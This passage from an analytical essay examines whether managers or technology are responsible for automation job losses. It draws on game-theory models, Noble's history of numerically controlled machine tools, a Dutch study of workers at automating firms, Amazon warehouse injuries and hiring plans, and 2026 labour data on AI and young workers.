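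This is theory, and it covers one industry in one period. The conclusion depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, spending would rise, and the same reasoning would show that firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which they would expect profits to fall. But they show that a firm can understand exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop it alone. This is a problem for the last step of Merchant's argument, because recognizing the decision is not enough to change it.

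They also warn that if only one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead. Countries would then be in the position of the two stores. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* makes the extreme version of this argument. It argues that physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the broad course of technology, and that barriers only delay it. Mechanize is a company that aims to automate work, but its commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, just as Brookings's donors don't refute Muro. The argument is much weaker, though, for a supermarket in Ohio, which doesn't compete with supermarkets abroad, than for a factory that exports its goods. Delay can also matter a great deal. The handloom weavers' wages collapsed in only about fifteen years, and a slower change could have let many of them keep weaving for the rest of their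 working lives.

### Responsible, predictable, changeable

Merchant's slogan combines three claims: that managers are responsible for job losses, that the losses are not a foregone conclusion, and that people can change the outcome. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, drivers choose how fast they drive and are responsible for it, but an insurer can still predict next year's crashes quite well, and a lower speed limit can still reduce them.

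The same is true of the two grocery stores. Each manager chooses whether to automate, but anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that both will, and a large enough tax would stop them. So Muro's forecast could be accurate even though he left the managers out of it. To refute a forecast, a critic has to find something wrong with its data or method, as economists did with the 47% figure when they analyzed tasks instead of occupations. Merchant was right that a prediction doesn't excuse anyone, but he sometimes wrote as if identifying who decides also made the outcome less certain.

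Munn later made a similar argument at book length in *Automation Is a Myth*. Munn holds that change comes about "through identifiable actors, with certain motivations, making concrete decisions", and that talk of inevitability conceals their interests. This is persuasive about responsibility. But the grocery stores are a reason for caution about Munn's insistence that other futures are possible, because everyone can identify the actors there, yet neither can change the result alone.

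Responsibility also comes in degrees, because refusing to automate has much worse consequences for a manager with many close rivals than for one with few. Managers share the responsibility with shareholders who press them to automate and legislators who could change the incentives but don't.

### Whose money, and whose savings?

Another Boing Boing reader thought it reasonable for owners to enjoy the proceeds of a machine they had bought with company money. The reader still wanted the gains shared, but on the grounds that the economy works badly otherwise, rather than out of fairness. This is a fair objection to Merchant's tone. He described automation as "quite often and quite simply" rich people finding ways to get richer, and he didn't explain why they shouldn't. But the objection accepts his main point that the owners decide, because it defends their right to do so. Ownership alone also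 doesn't settle what conditions a government may attach to a machine, since society limits what people may do with their property in many other cases, such as through safety rules.

Merchant does not discuss buyers in his article. He wrote that chief executives "send the savings upstream", but when the two grocery stores both automate, the savings go to shoppers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise note that their model measures money rather than goods, and so understates what people gain when better AI lowers prices. This matters more for some machines than others, since power looms lowered prices far more than self-checkout can. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since thousands of shoppers each save a little and a few cashiers lose their wages.

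Managers facing fierce competition have little choice, and buyers get most of the savings. Merchant's accusation therefore fits a small shop in a crowded market badly. It fits best at companies with few rivals, where managers have more choice and owners keep more of the money.

### Machine tools after the Second World War

Merchant usually wrote as if the machine already existed and the manager only had to decide whether to use it. The historian David Noble had shown in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) that managers also influence which machines get built. His essay is about machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts.

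To automate a machine tool, engineers had to get instructions onto a tape that the machine could follow. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller firms developed a method called record-playback, which still relied on the machinist's skill. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. Another method, numerical control, moved the planning to an office, where programmers turned the blueprint into mathematics, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and coded it as hundreds or thousands of separate instructions.

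Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly for this reason. After a demonstration of record-playback, one manager asked for a system "that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both projects at General Electric told Noble that numerical control gave management control of the process, "and why shouldn't we have it?" At a Connecticut plant, Noble asked two managers why machine operators couldn't write their own simple programs. They gave technical reasons, and Noble answered each one. One of the managers then smiled and confided that management didn't want operators to write programs.

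Noble admitted that control wasn't the only reason. The US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make, and numerical control promised bigger savings on tooling and labour. The military also spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, paying for more than 100 machines in contractors' factories. Noble stressed control because other historians had left it out. His argument is therefore strongest for ordinary workshops making simpler parts. For that work, record-playback was accurate to a thousandth of an inch and needed no programmers, but small firms never got the chance to buy it. Merchant's "management is" also looks too narrow, because the Air Force created the market.

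Noble expanded this research into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that December, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, wrote that small shops had chosen numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen it work well without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, disputed Kuttner's claim that small shops owned most of the machines, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them. But he also doubted Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers. If Kuttner was right about small shops, then machinists kept control of the same technology in some workplaces and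 lost it in others, which makes the manager's decision matter more.

Unions made a difference too. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers the computerised successors of Noble's machines from 1970 to 2010. Industries more exposed to them became more productive and employed fewer production workers, but union members were shielded from the job losses. This is good evidence that institutions affect who loses a job, though it doesn't show that unions saved jobs overall, since non-members may have borne the losses instead. Chen reports a weaker protection at Marriott, where hotel workers won a contract that requires the company to consult their union before it introduces new technology, though consultation doesn't give the union the power to block it.

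### When the worker decides

Merchant had already written about automation by workers rather than managers. For *The Coders Programming Themselves Out of a Job* (2018), published in The Atlantic, he exchanged messages with about a dozen programmers who said they had fully or almost fully automated their work. One of them, whom he called Gary, worked for a hotel chain in the 1990s and spent three months writing a spreadsheet program that did his whole job. Gary didn't tell his bosses exactly what he had done. He used the free time to learn the hotel's other systems and became a troubleshooter, which he loved.

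Other programmers fared worse. One wrote online in 2011 that his employer had kept his program, given it to a lower-paid worker to run, and fired him for insubordination. Most employment contracts give the employer the rights to anything a worker creates on company time, so several programmers kept their tools secret. One looped a recorded video on his screen so his boss would think he was working.

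Merchant couldn't check most of these stories, and people who lost their jobs quietly are less likely to tell theirs. But the stories show that deciding to automate a task is different from deciding what happens to the time it saves. Gary made both decisions and got a better job, while the fired programmer made only the first and his employer made the second. Merchant's argument that managers eliminate jobs fits the second decision better than the first.

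Jamie Woodcock, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Merchant that self-automation was a step forward but "still not a democratic process", because each programmer acts alone. Merchant agreed that colleagues should ideally decide together. The experience of one of his sources, a programmer who asked to be called Jordan, shows why. Jordan said he had once accidentally automated an entire department out of its work, and that he and his colleagues now generally kept their tools to themselves.

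## What automation did to workers, in evidence from late 2019 to 2026

In late 2019 Merchant turned to what happens to workers after a company automates, reporting on a study of Dutch companies in Gizmodo's *There’s an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It’s Just Mostly Invisible*. He wrote that there was no "robot apocalypse", and that automation did its damage slowly, by driving a few people at a time out of their jobs. Five years earlier he had repeated the forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs.

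*Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) followed about 5 million workers a year at 36,490 firms from 2000 to 2016. Its lead author, James Bessen, had argued that power looms created weaving jobs.

### How the Dutch study works

Dutch firms record what they pay outside specialists for automation services. These payments cover services such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, but the records don't show which a firm bought. Most firms spend little in a normal year, and some occasionally spend a lot. Bessen and colleagues defined an automation event as a year in which a firm's automation costs, as a share of its average total costs, were at least three times their average in its other years. A firm that normally spends 0.3% on automation would have an event in a year when it spent 0.9%. About 29% of firms had at least one event. Around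 a typical event, automation spending per worker rose from about €440 a year to about €1,900.

Firms that never had an event make a poor comparison because they grow more slowly. Bessen and colleagues therefore compared workers at a firm that was automating with workers at firms whose own event came at least five years later. For example, they compared people whose firm automated in 2003 with people whose firms automated in 2008 or after. Everyone had been with the same employer for at least three years, and the two groups matched on industry, year and income. The estimated effect is a difference between two changes:

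effect = (change in earnings at firms automating now) − (change in earnings at firms automating later)

This comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the event. Their earnings moved together in the years before it. Bessen and colleagues also assigned imaginary events to firms at random 100 times, and the estimated losses were almost never as large as those from the real events.

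A firm might still automate in the same year that something else goes wrong, so Bessen and colleagues repeated the analysis without certain firms. Leaving out those that had merged or restructured barely changed the results, but leaving out those that seemed to have a new senior manager made the losses somewhat smaller. Bessen and colleagues thought this suggested that automation sometimes comes with a new manager who is changing how the business works. This offers a little support for Merchant's claim that managers, not robots, eliminate jobs.

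### What the workers lost

Workers at automating firms lost 0.9% of a year's earnings in the year their firm automated and about 11% in total over five years, or €3,839 on average. Benefits replaced only €514 of this, or 13%. Daily pay hardly changed for those in work, so the loss came from time without a job, which rose by 18 days over the five years. In the fifth year, workers at automating firms had about a 12.4% chance of leaving their employer, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Firms' investments in computers caused no such losses.

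The average doesn't show how unevenly the loss probably fell. BenefitsPRO (2019) reported from an earlier draft that 8.5% of long-serving workers would have left after five years. That figure must count only extra departures, since nearly 9% of the comparison group left every year anyway. The average loss in that draft was 8% of a year's earnings. If the extra leavers bore all of it, each lost about 94% of a year's pay.

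Later versions of the study lowered the 11%. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) put the loss at 10% and the share covered by benefits at 15%. The published version, which has the same title (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), put the loss at 9%, with larger losses at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. Merchant happened to quote the highest of the four estimates, but the finding held up.

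He also wrote that after each event "employees are forced out". The study measures separations, meaning workers leaving an employer for any reason, and the data don't show who was fired and who quit. It's reasonable to guess that many were forced out, because the extra benefits were all unemployment insurance, which people who resign usually can't claim.

### "Millions of workers"

Merchant went well beyond the study by Bessen and colleagues when he wrote that automation "will add millions of workers to the unemployment rolls". They did not measure national unemployment, and in an early abstract they wrote that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, "both at the individual firms and in the workforce overall".

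A rough calculation suggests that Merchant's "millions" is plausible as a count of people who leave their jobs because of automation over many years, but much too high as an addition to unemployment at any one time. Bessen told him that the Dutch results would roughly carry over to the United States, which had about 150 million employees in 2019. At the Dutch rates, about 64% of them would be long-serving, and about 17% of those, or 16 million people, would see their firm automate within ten years. If 8.5% of that group left because of it, there would be 1.4 million extra departures in a decade. But if the 16 million averaged 18 extra days without work, only about 80,000 people would be out of a job because of automation on a typical day. The real number could be several times higher, because large firms automate more often and American losses may be worse.

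The calculation also leaves out hiring, and firms that automate tend to grow. In the 2020 draft, employment at automating firms grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than at other firms. But *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that this growth slows markedly around the time a firm automates. A firm can therefore expand over a decade and still push workers out in the years when it automates.

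Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied Dutch firms that imported industrial robots between 2009 and 2020. These firms produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people than similar firms. But wages fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine blue-collar work, and rose by 3.4% for everyone else. About half of these wage changes reflected differences in who worked at the firms. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the changes shrank to a 1% fall and a 1.5% rise. Employment at competing firms fell, so some of the adopters' growth came at their rivals' expense.

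*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) argues that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Replacing these workers can make even a so-so technology worth buying. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the growth in US income inequality from 1980 to 2016 to automation, including about 10 percentage points from replacing workers who earned such a premium. This supports Merchant's view that companies often automate to cut the payroll. Acemoglu told MIT News, "It's all a choice, 100 percent," but competition can leave a single firm little room to choose differently.

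### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Merchant's best-known piece on Amazon's warehouses is fiction. In October 2019 The New York Times published his opinion article, written as if from the future, about a "fully automated" Amazon site that still needed people. According to Boing Boing's *Amazon PR accidentally confirms the existence of a fictional dystopian Amazon technology* (2019), the company's press office responded as if the site were real. The evidence about actual warehouses comes from other reporters.

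Robots had not replaced warehouse workers by late 2019. O'Brien (2019), in *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt*, found that people were working alongside them and suffering new kinds of stress and injury. In 2020 Reveal, an American investigative newsroom, reported that from 2016 to 2019 serious injuries were more than 50% more frequent at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. It also reported that quotas for pickers, who take items off the shelves to fill orders, had risen from about 100 items an hour to about 400.

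Amazon, however, argues in a company report that robots make the work less demanding because people walk less. A spokesperson cited the report in Vox's *How the Amazon Way is transforming the future of work*. The company also said it had spent $300 million on safety in 2021 and employed nearly 8,000 safety staff.

Amazon's point about walking may well be true, and it helps to explain the injuries. The robots carry shelves to a picker who stays in one place. Raising the rate from 100 items an hour to 400 cuts the time for each item from 36 seconds to nine, and means handling 4,000 items in ten hours of continuous work. Nobody could keep up that pace while walking the aisles, so the robots made the higher quota possible. But Amazon could have set the quota at 200, which would have left 18 seconds per item and still doubled output.

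Reveal's comparison can't separate the effect of the robots from that of the higher quotas, since both arrived together. Machines also hurt some workers directly. In a survey of Amazon workers described by The Nation, nearly a quarter of reported injuries involved machinery, though "machinery" can include much more than robots. About two-thirds of workers said they felt pain at work.

After spending time in an Amazon warehouse, the reporter of North Bay Business Journal's *Inside an Amazon warehouse, robots' ways rub off on humans* accepted that monitoring software can make workers feel spied on, but thought the problem "may be less with Amazon than with technology itself". Quotas are hard to blame on the technology, because an employer can change a target without replacing the software.

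Automation can also make warehouse work easier. Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries* recounts a season's work at PIT9, a new Amazon sorting centre, which the writer found less physically demanding than the older type, where people stacked packages by hand all day. This is one person's experience of sorting rather than picking, but it is a reason to think that the pace does more harm than the robots. A Senate investigation led by Bernie Sanders drew attention to injuries in 2024. They remained a concern the next year, when Amazon was designing robots to take over repetitive motions (Fortune, 2025).

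### Jobs that Amazon plans not to create

PIT9 also shows how a growing company can need fewer workers. An older centre, PIT5, had employed 500 full-time and 200 seasonal workers, according to a consultant quoted by Truthdig. PIT9 handled about 80% more packages with 323 full-time and 159 seasonal workers, or about 2.6 times as many packages per worker. At PIT5's rate, Amazon would have needed 1,260 workers for the same volume instead of 482.

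Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, according to a New York Times report quoted by apicciano in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. The report was based on internal planning documents. Fortune (2025) summarised the plan as automating 75% of operations and avoiding more than 160,000 US hires by 2027, which would save about 30 cents per item. Amazon responded that it was about to hire 250,000 seasonal workers. RetailWire reported that Amazon's head of operations, Udit Madan, also said savings from automation help create better-paid jobs. Madan also said nearly 5,000 people had been through a machine-maintenance apprenticeship since 2019, which is about 3% of the number Amazon reportedly hoped not to hire.

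Fewer warehouse jobs may not be entirely bad. In another article, Fortune (2025) asked whether labour advocates should welcome robots that take over punishing work. So many people quit or got fired that some Amazon teams had warned of running out of people to hire. With that much turnover, a company can shrink its workforce without announcing layoffs. The benefit to workers then depends on whether the people it doesn't hire can find better jobs.

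The documents also support Merchant's argument about language better than his own collection of headlines did. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) reports that they show Amazon deliberately avoiding terms such as "automation" and "AI". Merchant had complained in 2019 that talk of robots hid the managers' role, and Amazon's preferred wording would hide the robots as well.

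### Merchant after ChatGPT

Merchant stopped writing daily about automation to work on Blood in the Machine, his book about the Luddites. The Los Angeles Times announced him as its technology columnist in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the column belongs to a later period than his articles for Motherboard and Gizmodo. The newspaper laid him off a year later when it cut more than 20% of its newsroom. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on his newsletter, which shares the book's title and covers how generative AI affects workers and consumers.

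In 2026 an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked Merchant about "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts a company wanted to make anyway. The interviewer suggested that if AI was mostly an excuse and the technology failed, the trend might soon end. Merchant replied that he "would definitely not go so far".

Merchant was still suspicious of executives' motives, but he had not concluded that the threat to workers was imaginary. This is consistent with his 2019 article on self-checkout, in which workers could lose hours even to machines that worked badly. But his place in the debate had changed. In 2014 he had warned of mass job loss. Now the interviewer remarked that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were voicing more extreme worries about jobs than some people on the left.

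### Labour data from 2026

The best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In an earlier version, they found that employers had reduced employment rather than pay, and that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work instead of assisting with it. Experienced workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

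This looks like gradual loss, but it falls on people at the start of their careers, whereas the Dutch study found the largest losses among older workers. The findings don't support forecasts of mass job loss. They also make it unlikely that AI is only an excuse for cuts, because companies that wanted a pretext would have no obvious reason to cut most where AI can do the work.

In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France also found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. French employers seem to be taking on fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff. Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, so the timing alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

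Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

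Even at face value, 208,000 job cuts are far too few to amount to mass job loss. The count can't show how often AI is an excuse, because it records only the reasons companies gave. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all. The count also misses gradual job loss almost entirely. It would not include a Dutch worker who quit after a reorganisation, a French graduate who never got an interview, or any of the 160,000 people Amazon hoped not to hire.
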